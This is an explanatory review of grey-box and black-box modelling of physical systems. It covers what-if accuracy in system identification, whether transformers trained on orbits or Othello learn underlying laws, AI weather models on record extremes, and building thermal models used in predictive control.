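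Ordinary tests are still useful. Across the simulated plants and the models, ordinary forecast error and what-if error had a rank correlation of 0.92, so ranking by either would have given much the same order. The inputs were random and strong, and most of what a model had to forecast was a response to them. But when a plant mostly continues what it was already doing, as a heated building does, a model can forecast well and still get the effect of a change wrong.

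### What fine-tuning repaired

The weak response was largely due to Chronos-2's training data. Won trained it further for 26 minutes on a single desktop-class chip, using 3,000 simulated records from five of the seven types of plant. The Wiener–Hammerstein error fell from 0.80 to 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the best structure-free identifier. A smaller network designed for identification reached 0.22 after training on the same records, so most of the gain came from the data rather than from Chronos-2 itself.

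The Wiener–Hammerstein test plants came from the same generator as the training plants, with different constants. The training included neither friction nor hysteresis (a dependence on past loading). The fine-tuned model still beat the structure-free identifiers by a small margin on friction, and it was level with them on hysteresis once Won compared them plant by plant. ARX remained far ahead on the simple oscillator.

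Won also gave the models a record of the slow, delayed plant driven by a single sine wave. Such a record contains the response at only one frequency, and ARX had an error of 0.78 when predicting the response to other inputs. The fine-tuned model's error was 0.23, because its extra training on many similar plants had given it an inductive bias that supplied information missing from the record. This bias partly substitutes for physical equations, although nobody can read it off the network as one can read an equation.

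On measured data the picture was less favourable. On the real Wiener–Hammerstein circuit, fine-tuning cut the forecast error from 0.556 to 0.182, but a polynomial NARX model reached 0.125. On the tanks, the fine-tuned model and the classical methods were about equal. On the Silverbox, fine-tuning made Chronos-2 worse, with an error of 0.629 instead of 0.544, while ARX had 0.077. The Silverbox completes an oscillation in about nine readings, faster than the oscillators in the training set. Resampling its record so that each oscillation covered more readings reduced the fine-tuned model's error to 0.268, so the mismatch in speed explains part of the failure. (Won left out the positioning machine with friction, because its record repeats every 624 readings and a program that simply copied the past would have had no error at all.)

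### How much data physical knowledge replaces

Won varied the physics much more than the amount of data. In *From Grey-Box to Green-Box*, Bradley, Jones and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data, working mostly with measurements from real structures. They work in structural health monitoring, in which engineers use sensors to track the condition of bridges and aircraft. They scored errors on a scale where 100 means a model does no better than predicting the average every time.

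Bradley and colleagues tested grey-box and black-box models on predicting how the deck of the Tamar suspension bridge in England moves, using data from September to January. A model trained on the first weeks therefore had to predict movement in colder weather than its training data covered. The grey-box version started from a straight-line relation between temperature and movement and used a flexible statistical method, a Gaussian process, to learn what the line missed. It got its error below 30 with the first 10 per cent of the record, whereas the black-box version needed 30 per cent. But to get below 10, the grey-box version needed 70 per cent and the black-box version needed 30. The straight line did not fully describe the bridge, and Bradley and colleagues suggest that subtracting it may have left a more complicated pattern to learn. When they used neural networks instead of Gaussian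 processes, the grey-box version needed less data at every level of accuracy.

A second test on the same bridge concerned its shaking in the wind. The training data covered only winds up to 30 miles per hour. The grey-box model included a lift force that grows with the square of the wind speed and acts only in strong winds from certain directions. It stayed more accurate than the black-box model as the training data grew from 100 to 1,000 readings, because none of the added readings came from stronger winds. In a test on a metal plate with holes, the grey-box model was given the positions of the edges, and its advantage was large with few readings but disappeared with many.

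Physical knowledge did not always help. Bradley and colleagues converted raw sensor readings into forces and pressures before giving them to a model that predicts the strain in an aircraft's wing. The neural network did slightly better with the raw readings, whatever the amount of data, apparently because some of them already had a nearly linear relation to the strain. The choice of cases favours grey-box models, because Bradley and colleagues picked examples in which physics had previously improved performance.

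In contrast, *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems* reports that, across thousands of networks trained on simulated systems, error fell with more data in much the same way whether or not the network's form respected the conservation and loss of energy. The main simulations had no noise and gave the exact rate of change of every state, which removes much of the difficulty that physical knowledge helps with. A rule about energy also gives a model much less information than a formula for the lift on a bridge.

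### What readability costs in accuracy

Benchmark scores don't measure whether a person can interpret the model, as Champneys and colleagues acknowledge. Cruz, Renczes and colleagues (2025) measured both benchmark performance and interpretability in *State-Space Kolmogorov Arnold Networks for Interpretable Nonlinear System Identification*. Their model, SS-KAN, adds a Kolmogorov-Arnold network to a linear state-space model. The network consists of curves that each depend on one variable, so an engineer can plot them. A penalty during fitting shrinks the curves that are not needed to fit the data.

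| Model | Silverbox error (mV) | Wiener–Hammerstein error (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13.5 | 56.2 |
| SS-KAN | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| SUBNET | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Polynomial state-space | 0.3 | 0.4 |

SS-KAN's error was thirteen times that of the best black-box model on the Silverbox and more than fifty times on the Wiener–Hammerstein circuit. In return, its curves showed what kind of nonlinearity each circuit contains. For the Silverbox, the effect of position on the change in velocity was close to

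−996x³ + 12.8x² − 24.6x − 0.115

which is mostly a cubic, as it should be for a stiffening spring. For the other circuit, the curve rose in a straight line and then flattened, as the diode's effect does.

The coefficients do not give the stiffness of the spring, though, because the linear part of the model can also represent a force proportional to x. The −24.6 is only one share of that force. Cruz and colleagues also supplied some of the structure. For the Wiener–Hammerstein circuit, they placed a single curve between two linear blocks and took starting values from the published design of the filters. Someone who did not know a machine's layout might get curves that are harder to interpret.

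A readable model may be as accurate as a black-box model when the engineer knows the right form. Noël and Schoukens (2018), in *Grey-box State-space Identification of Nonlinear Mechanical Vibrations*, fitted the Silverbox with a grey-box model of 13 parameters and got about the same error as a black-box model with 37. Noël, Schoukens and Kerschen had earlier found, in *A comparison of grey-box and black-box approaches in nonlinear state-space modelling*, that the grey-box model had markedly smaller errors than a black-box model with a similar number of parameters. The validation data in the 2018 study had the same strength as the training data, so that result doesn't test extrapolation. SS-KAN's loss of accuracy therefore comes from one method of finding an unknown form, and other methods may lose less.

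### What simulated plants cannot show

A simulated plant obeys its equations exactly, but even a simple laboratory circuit does not. The designers of the Silverbox intended a purely cubic spring, but its response is slightly lopsided, and Noël and Schoukens needed an x² term to describe it. In the Wiener–Hammerstein circuit, the filters and the diode affect one another electrically, so the real device does not exactly match its diagram. Both differences are small, and engineers know about them. In an old pump or a bridge, such differences may be large and unknown, and a grey-box model that scores 0.00 in simulation could be wrong about the real machine in ways that the simulation cannot reveal.

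Results also depend on which plants the researcher chose to simulate. Won's set had no plants that switch abruptly between operating modes and few, if any, whose output first moves the wrong way when the input changes, as the water level in a boiler can. A model that does well on the whole set might fail on either kind.

Only simulations give exact answers to what-if questions. Engineers can approximate these answers for a bench device by letting it settle to the same state before trying each input. They cannot do this with a bridge in a gale, so they have to infer how accurate what-if predictions are from the accuracy of ordinary forecasts, tests on simulations of similar structures, and any experiments the owners allow.

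## Whether an accurate predictor has learned the underlying law

Accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model contains the right law of motion, which would let it answer what-if questions correctly even where nobody could test the answers. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object that circles a fixed centre at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1. Its motion fits a pull of 1/r² and a pull of r equally well, because both equal 1 at that distance. A longer recording of the orbit or a larger network would not distinguish the two laws, but releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 could, because the pull there is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. With a sensor error of 0.1, one reading shortly after the release leaves a 25 per cent chance of picking the wrong law, and sixteen releases reduce that chance to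 0.3 per cent.

Elongated orbits also distinguish an inverse-square pull from a linear one. Under an inverse-square pull, the attracting body is off centre, at a focus of the ellipse, while under a linear pull it is at the centre. Records of many elliptical orbits therefore contain evidence for Newton's law, and researchers can test whether a network trained to predict such orbits learns it.

### A transformer trained on orbits

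Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets obeying Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, with 109 million coefficients on these simulations. The network learned to predict the next position from only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, without masses, speeds or forces. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could treat positions like words. Each bin was about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

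On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for). Repeating the last position gave a mean squared error about 6,000 times as large as the network's. In simulation, after the network had run for 100 steps on its own outputs, its error was still about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last measured position.

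Kepler could also predict the positions of planets accurately, from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's law explained those shapes and applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned that law or only how to predict orbits.

### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias probe examines how a network learns a new task from a few examples. When the examples are consistent with more than one answer, the network's inductive bias determines which one it gives. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should therefore extrapolate according to the state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

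The simplest case in the paper is a piece that moves along a line of five positions. A network learns to continue lists of moves, each of which is left, right or stay. From position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then has four steps:

1. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and pick 100 move lists, each with the label of the position where it ends.
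2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples.
3. They record the labels that the copy predicts for other move lists.
4. They go back to the original network and repeat the process with new labels, until they have 100 copies.

Two lists that end at the same position should get the same label from every copy, and two that end at different positions should often get different labels. The probe scores each requirement separately, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

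For orbits, each label is a number computed from the state by a random linear formula. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that learns from the same examples but receives the true state. If the network extrapolated from the state, it would give two points similar answers whenever the oracle did. Instead, its answers often differed between very similar states, and it often gave similar answers for states that were far apart.

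### Five formulas for one force

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. They began with the planets of our solar system, giving the network the true force at one per cent of the positions. The force on a planet always points towards the sun, but many of the predicted forces pointed in other directions.

Next they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search through combinations of simple functions for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and three did not contain the distance. The same search returned Newton's m₁m₂/r² every time when applied to the oracle's predictions. The oracle only averaged the forces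 at the two most similar labelled states, so recovering the law did not require a sophisticated learner.

The comparison somewhat favoured the oracle, which received the masses. A planet with a ten-thousandth of another's mass can follow almost the same orbit, yet the force on it is ten thousand times weaker, so it is hard to infer the strength of the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by labelling two points in every test system, after which only the distance varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move, and the search still returned a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ. The poorly predicted force arrows are stronger evidence, because the direction of the force does not depend on the masses.

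The disagreement among the five formulas shows that no short formula described the network's predictions well. The five formulas don't mean that the network contains five laws, because the samples were random sets of points from a single fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions in an orbit and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor, even though such models learn from large amounts of text about physics. These models are now several generations old. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa limits the question to whether AI has made the leap to a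 world model "so far".

### Boards that allow the same moves

The board game Othello shows more clearly what a network may learn in place of the state. Players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares, and each move can flip tiles of the other colour. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the move lists of 20 million games, without showing them a board. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time.

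On the probe, the same transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training had made the network worse at telling boards apart, apparently because different boards can allow the same legal moves. The trained network's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not. Networks fine-tuned to draw the board often drew a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right set of moves, which is all a network needs to know to predict a legal move.

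The trained transformer had still learned something about the board that the probe's scores do not reflect. After fine-tuning to identify which player had more tiles, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights.

### Two past positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to the bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so at first the lists for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones. It has to learn from data which bins are close together.

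Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to test how well Vafa and colleagues' network represented positions. In this method, the researcher freezes the network, records its internal numbers for many inputs, and finds the weighted sum that best matches a chosen quantity. A high R² means that one fixed set of weights recovers the quantity accurately across those inputs. For the coordinates in this network, R² was only about 0.86. The probe reconstructed a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud, and a network that represents positions so poorly would have trouble computing distances, let alone forces.

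Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as plain numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and got worse predictions. Such a network's errors can build up until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random errors to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to handle imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

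They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because to a close approximation

next position = 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. At a distance of 1 from the sun, with the time step of 0.2 and an acceleration of 1, that term moves the planet 0.04 towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute this correction, which amounts to calculating the force. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

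| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Error in long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

An R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about 32 per cent of the quantity's normal spread, and an R² of 0.999 about 3 per cent. The network with the longer memory therefore encoded the ellipse precisely and the force only roughly. It still predicted better, so choosing between these networks by prediction error would have favoured the one further from the mechanism. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

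The experiment was simpler than the one by Vafa and colleagues to which it responded, because every orbit had the same sun and the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varied tenfold. A network would need at least three positions to infer that mass, since two give a planet's speed but not its acceleration. The two-position network had learned the pull of one particular sun, not Newton's general law of gravitation.

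Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would predict better in situations unlike its training data. A brief push from a rocket would be a good test. Two readings after the push, the short-memory network's input would contain only the new motion, which is enough for its prediction. The other network's input would still include 98 positions from the old ellipse, and its training included no paths made of two ellipses.

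In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the work, Liu argues that many world models can serve a single task equally well. For example, people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations. He suggests training networks on more varied tasks, because fitting ellipses fails when the motion is chaotic, whereas Newton's laws still apply.

### What fine-tuning and probes can miss

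Fine-tuning tests which of its existing representations a network uses to learn something new. A network could represent force accurately and still fail the test if the extra training did not use that representation. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows how this can happen. Park trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers, and its internal numbers formed a recognisable map of the world. He then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one task at a time. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant extent. After fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. The network had the map in both cases, so the difference came from the fine-tuning task.

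A network can also produce wrong outputs after learning the right law. For example, it would predict the wrong orbit if its estimate of the planet's starting speed were wrong. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) similarly argues that a network that generates unrealistic video may still have learned the law.

A linear probe can only find a quantity that the researcher has thought of and written in a suitable form. Vafa and colleagues recall that earlier probes of Othello networks gave different results depending on whether researchers described the tiles by colour or by whose turn it was. Liu and colleagues knew to look for forces and ellipses because physicists had already discovered both. If a network had predicted orbits by a third method, neither probe would have identified it.

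Even when a probe recovers a quantity from a network, the network may not use that quantity or correctly predict how it will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They built a model that stored the true state exactly but predicted the next state with random errors. As the errors grew, probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the model's predictions became steadily less useful for control.

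Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested three kinds of trained agent on simple machines and found that some performed their tasks well even though their internal predictions soon went wrong. One agent, TD-MPC2, has an internal model of the dynamics as well as parts trained to earn rewards. When they removed the reward-trained parts and planned with the dynamics alone, the agent did much worse at controlling a pendulum and the cart from camera images, because the removed parts had been making up for an inaccurate model.

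Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a quantity inside the network and checking whether the output changes as it should. According to IAIFI, a physics and AI institute, a team led by Subhash Kantamneni and Ziming Liu combined such interventions with probes to study a transformer that predicts the motion of oscillators. They concluded that the transformer calculates the next position and velocity by multiplying the current ones by a fixed set of numbers, a standard way of solving the oscillator equation.

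### Adding physics to the predictor

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the task of predicting the next position, but added physical structure in several ways. They then repeated the force test on eight planets at two time steps, with 25 labelled forces for each orbit. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

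A plain transformer averaged 0.34. The best version averaged 0.54, which is what arrows 57 degrees off would score. It used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own internal numbers would change as a planet moved, a task that involved no masses or forces. The improvement is large, but the result is still far from Newton's law, and each network was trained only once.

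The ranking of these networks depended on whether the test concerned positions, forces or conservation. The version that made the best ordinary forecasts had an added component that computed the distances and relative motion between bodies. Its mean squared error was 0.063, compared with 0.140 for the version with the most accurate forces. A simpler version, with a forecast error of 0.203, was best at conserving angular momentum, which stays constant as a real planet moves around its star. On very elongated orbits and longer simulations, the version with the most accurate forces also made the best forecasts.

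### Formulas taken out of networks

Symbolic regression can extract good force laws as well as expose bad ones. Miles Cranmer and colleagues used it this way in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). If six particles attract one another, the acceleration of each is a sum of five forces, and a direct search for the whole formula has too many combinations to try. So they used a graph network, in which one small network computes a "message" for each pair of particles and another turns the sum of a particle's messages into its acceleration. They limited how much information a message could contain, which made it behave like a force. They then only had to use symbolic regression to fit a formula to one pair at a time.

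According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a later version of this method recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of real motion in the Solar System. Vafa and colleagues point out that its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network. The network therefore had to find the force, but it did not have to learn that forces cause acceleration.

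Several results from 2026 also recover known laws. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a general-purpose predictor learned from unlabelled orbits, and its internal frequencies scaled with orbit size to the power −1.4991. The exponent in Kepler's third law is −1.5, which means that an orbit four times as wide has an eighth of the frequency. In *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026), a network with built-in mechanics learned a force that acts only among three particles together, with an error of about 2 per cent. This was followed by a symbolic search.

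*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) describes a method that fits a neural network to data and then uses the network's slopes to break the problem into parts. For instance, if the slope in one variable never changes with another variable, the function is a sum of two parts that the computer can search separately. On data without noise, the method recovered all 120 equations in a standard test set of physics formulas, which no earlier method had done.

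Other work from 2026 found new formulas by searching data directly, without first training a network to predict the system. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, built formulas in stages and found a new way to relate the aerodynamic coefficients of different aircraft. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression*, used a language model to narrow the search. Their formulas for properties such as a material's resistance to compression are simpler and more accurate than earlier ones. None of these 2026 results is a new law extracted from a general-purpose predictor.

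Networks have led to new physics when researchers designed their parts to have a physical meaning. The graph network method produced a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in a detailed simulation. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) trained a network on laboratory measurements of dusty plasma, in which tiny charged particles float in an ionised gas. The forces are non-reciprocal, meaning that the push of one particle on another need not equal the push back. The researchers built the experiment's symmetries into the network and allowed for differences between particles, so it was a grey-box model. It accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the forces, and two independent ways of inferring the particles' masses from it agreed.

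## Black-box and grey-box models in weather forecasting, buildings and robots

The researchers who studied dusty plasma could design an experiment to suit their network, but weather forecasters and building engineers have to work with whatever conditions arise. Their data often contain few examples of the conditions that matter most.

### Record-breaking weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. Most of its equations come from physics, with simplified formulas for processes too small for the grid, so it belongs near the white end of Ljung's scale. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict how one state of the atmosphere follows another.

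*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models from 2023 with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. The test years were 2018 and 2020. A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the source of most of the training data. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These figures count every grid cell and time separately, so a single heatwave could contribute many records.

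Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made). All three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in short-range forecasts and narrowed beyond five days.

In two-day forecasts, the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, mainly because they underestimated the heat, cold or wind. HRES had nearly the same error on cold records whatever the margin, and it underestimated large heat and wind records only mildly. The AI models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

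### Averages and single runs

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. Both point out that the three AI models give a single forecast instead of a range, and that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose today's observations leave temperatures of 36, 38 and 40 degrees equally likely for Thursday. The best forecast is 38, whether judged by squared error or by absolute error, which some models minimise instead. If the record is 39, only a temperature of 40 breaks it, so this forecast will be 2 degrees too low every time the record falls, although nothing is wrong with it. Choosing days with more extreme outcomes makes the shortfall larger, so an error that grows with the margin by which the record is broken does not prove that a model cannot extrapolate.

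*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why HRES did better on records. HRES is a single physical run, not an average, so it can reach the extremes. But HRES must also have had some other advantage on record days. If a single run were equally likely to give 36, 38 or 40 degrees regardless of the actual temperature, its forecasts on those days would also average 38, and its typical error would be 2.6 degrees, compared with 2 for the average.

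Part of that advantage may come from the data that stand in for the truth. No instrument measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with reconstructions that combine observations with a physics-based model. One is ERA5, which supplied the training data for the AI models, and another is the European Centre's own operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues judged the main AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. (They also compared HRES with operational versions of two AI models on the same analysis, and HRES still did better on the records.)

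In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid with the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against the operational analysis. HRES forecast the strength of record winds better under every combination of references. The evidence for a weakness in the older AI models is therefore firmer for wind than for temperature.

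### Newer AI models

In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, the climate scientist Leonardo Olivetti calls the three AI models an "older generation". Newer models produce an ensemble of several dozen forecasts that represent different possible outcomes. An ensemble can give a record some probability even when the average forecast stays below the record.

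Wessel and colleagues compared two such models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble in forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They also tested a statistically corrected version of the ensemble. The first column of figures below covers lead times from 12 hours to five days. The second gives the improvement over the physics-based ensemble in a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms.

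| Forecast system | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in score, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | baseline |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

On the records, the average of the physics-based ensemble had a typical error of 2.8 to 4.1 degrees, depending on the lead time. The other three systems had errors of 1.4 to 2.9 degrees.

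These results also depend on which dataset is used to check the forecasts. The operational analysis, used here, contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When checked against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost most of their advantage and did worse than the physics-based one on some scores. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. They found that 50 to 52 per cent of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

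Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, at lead times of up to ten days. When evaluated against ERA5, the AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold records in almost every comparison. For wind, one small AI model did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme records at long lead times.

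A model can score better overall and still be less accurate when a record is broken. In two-day forecasts, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from cases in which no record was broken, because it gave those records a lower probability. When a record was broken, its error was 3 per cent larger than the physics-based ensemble's. On the most extreme heat records it was 18 per cent larger, although there were only 28 of those.

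A local record may also fall within the range of the network's training data from other places. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the training data cover both cities. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because the storm resembled earlier ones elsewhere. None of the three studies systematically compares forecasts of extreme rainfall.

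### Adding data to weather physics

The corrected ensemble in the table is a grey-box model, since it keeps the physics and fits a short formula to its errors. For each place and lead time, the corrected temperature is

a + b × (ensemble average) + a yearly wave

and a second formula widens or narrows the spread. Wessel and colleagues fitted the constants to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction brought the share of missed records down to the level of the AI ensembles, but the corrected forecasts implied about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, which helps explain their lower score.

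Hybrid weather models put neural networks inside the physical calculation. NeuralGCM, for example, combines equations for the motion of the atmosphere with learned components. It does not forecast the temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues left it out of their main comparison and assessed it separately on temperatures higher up. Its performance on surface heat records is therefore still unknown. Zhang and colleagues consider hybrids promising because physics could help them extrapolate. KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that the researchers recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel until hybrids have been shown to work.

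### Heating a building

Nobody can change the weather to test a forecast, but a building engineer can turn on the heating. The usual grey-box model of a building treats it like an electrical circuit. Temperature corresponds to voltage and heat flow to current. The walls resist the flow of heat, and the building stores heat as a capacitor stores charge. For a single room,

C × (rate of change of T) = (T_out − T)/R + A × sunshine + heating

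where T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, R the resistance, C the capacity and A the effective window area. Suppose a house loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree of difference from outdoors, so that R is 10 degrees per kilowatt, and that C is 2 kilowatt-hours per degree. At 20 degrees inside and 0 outside, the house loses 2 kilowatts. With the heating off and no sun, it cools at first by 1 degree an hour. With 3 kilowatts of heating, it warms by half a degree an hour. A common extension gives the walls a temperature and a capacity of their own, and the wall temperature is then a hidden state.

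Engineers use such models in predictive control. Every 15 or 30 minutes, a computer uses the model and a weather forecast to find the cheapest heating plan that keeps the rooms comfortable. It carries out the first step of the plan, takes new measurements and plans again.

### A trial in an occupied apartment

Bünning, Huber and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods*, ran predictive control for 156 days in two bedrooms of an occupied apartment near Zurich, using three kinds of model. The first, a lightly physical grey-box model, was linear with about 52 coefficients. Its inputs came from the heat equation, and its coefficients could not be negative, so that heating could never lower the predicted temperature. The second was a random forest, which sorts past situations into groups and fits a small linear model to each, and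 the third was a neural network with about 1,000 coefficients.

All three controlled the rooms acceptably. Predictive control used an estimated 26 to 33 per cent less heating energy and 32 to 49 per cent less cooling energy than the apartment's ordinary thermostat control, depending on the bedroom. These figures pool the different models, because Bünning and colleagues had too few days with each to compare their savings. Some of the savings came from allowing a wider range of temperatures at certain times of day.

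The models differed more in how much data and work they needed. In a separate test on recorded data, the neural network predicted poorly after one or two weeks of training data and much better after four. The random forest did fairly well after one week but improved little with more data. The linear model had the lowest median error at every amount of data, even with most of a year. The researchers had to experiment at length with inputs and settings for the forest and the network, whereas the heat equation supplied the linear model's inputs and left only two settings to choose.

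The linear model could predict poorly when trained on a short record, because it used a separate coefficient for sunshine in each part of the day. If the training weeks came from winter, there was no early-morning or late-evening sun from which to estimate two of those coefficients, and summer predictions could be badly wrong.

### Good predictions and costly control

Predictive control requires more of a model than forecasting does, because the computer has to compare heating plans that nobody has tried. In *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control*, Raisch, Germann and colleagues (2026) show how much the two can differ. They fitted resistance-capacitance models and a plain neural network to data from eight simulated and three real buildings, then used the models to control the simulated buildings.

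With 12 days of training data, the network's typical error over a day was 0.32 degrees in the simulated buildings, compared with 0.92 to 1.36 degrees for the grey-box models. But when the network was used to plan the heating, its average score was 5,503, on a scale where lower is better and which combines heating use with a heavy penalty for uncomfortable temperatures. The best grey-box method scored 177, and a simple controller without any model scored 265.

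Raisch and colleagues think the network extrapolated poorly. Its training data came from normal operation and included only the heating that the existing controller had chosen. A predictive controller makes the problem worse because it searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and so tends to find inputs for which the model is too optimistic. Networks can control buildings well if their training data include deliberately varied heating, but occupants may not put up with the variation.

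In the three real buildings, the network became the best predictor only once it had 48 days of data. With 12 days of data, the best grey-box method had an error of 0.47 degrees. Raisch and colleagues did not use any of the models to control these buildings.

Raisch and colleagues describe two less one-sided comparisons by Phillip Stoffel and colleagues. In a simulated office, a neural network saved 8.4 per cent of the energy and a resistance-capacitance model saved 7.2 per cent. In a real building, where all the models were black-box, the neural network made the best predictions but a linear model gave the best control.

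### When cooling appears to warm the room

A network trained on data from a well-run building can learn the wrong effect of heating on temperature. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20.8 degrees with 3 kilowatts of heating on cold days, and at 21.2 degrees with 1 kilowatt on mild days. A network could fit these data by learning that each extra kilowatt lowers the temperature by 0.2 degrees, or by predicting the temperature from the weather alone. Either way, it would predict well as long as the thermostat kept controlling the heating.

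In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) trained a recurrent network on data from a Swiss apartment. It fitted the training data better than their other models, but when they changed the heating and cooling inputs, it sometimes predicted a warmer room with cooling than with heating.

Their remedy is to split the predicted temperature into two parts, T = D + E. A neural network calculates D from sunshine and the time, and does not receive the heating, the outdoor temperature or the temperature next door. Those go only into E, which follows

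E(next) = E + a × heating − b(T − T_out) − c(T − T_neighbour)

Cooling counts as negative heating and has its own constant in place of a. Working through the steps shows that one extra unit of heating raises the temperature j steps later by

a(1 − b − c)^(j−1)

which is positive as long as a, b and c are positive and b + c is less than 1. The network cannot reverse the effect, because D does not depend on the heating.

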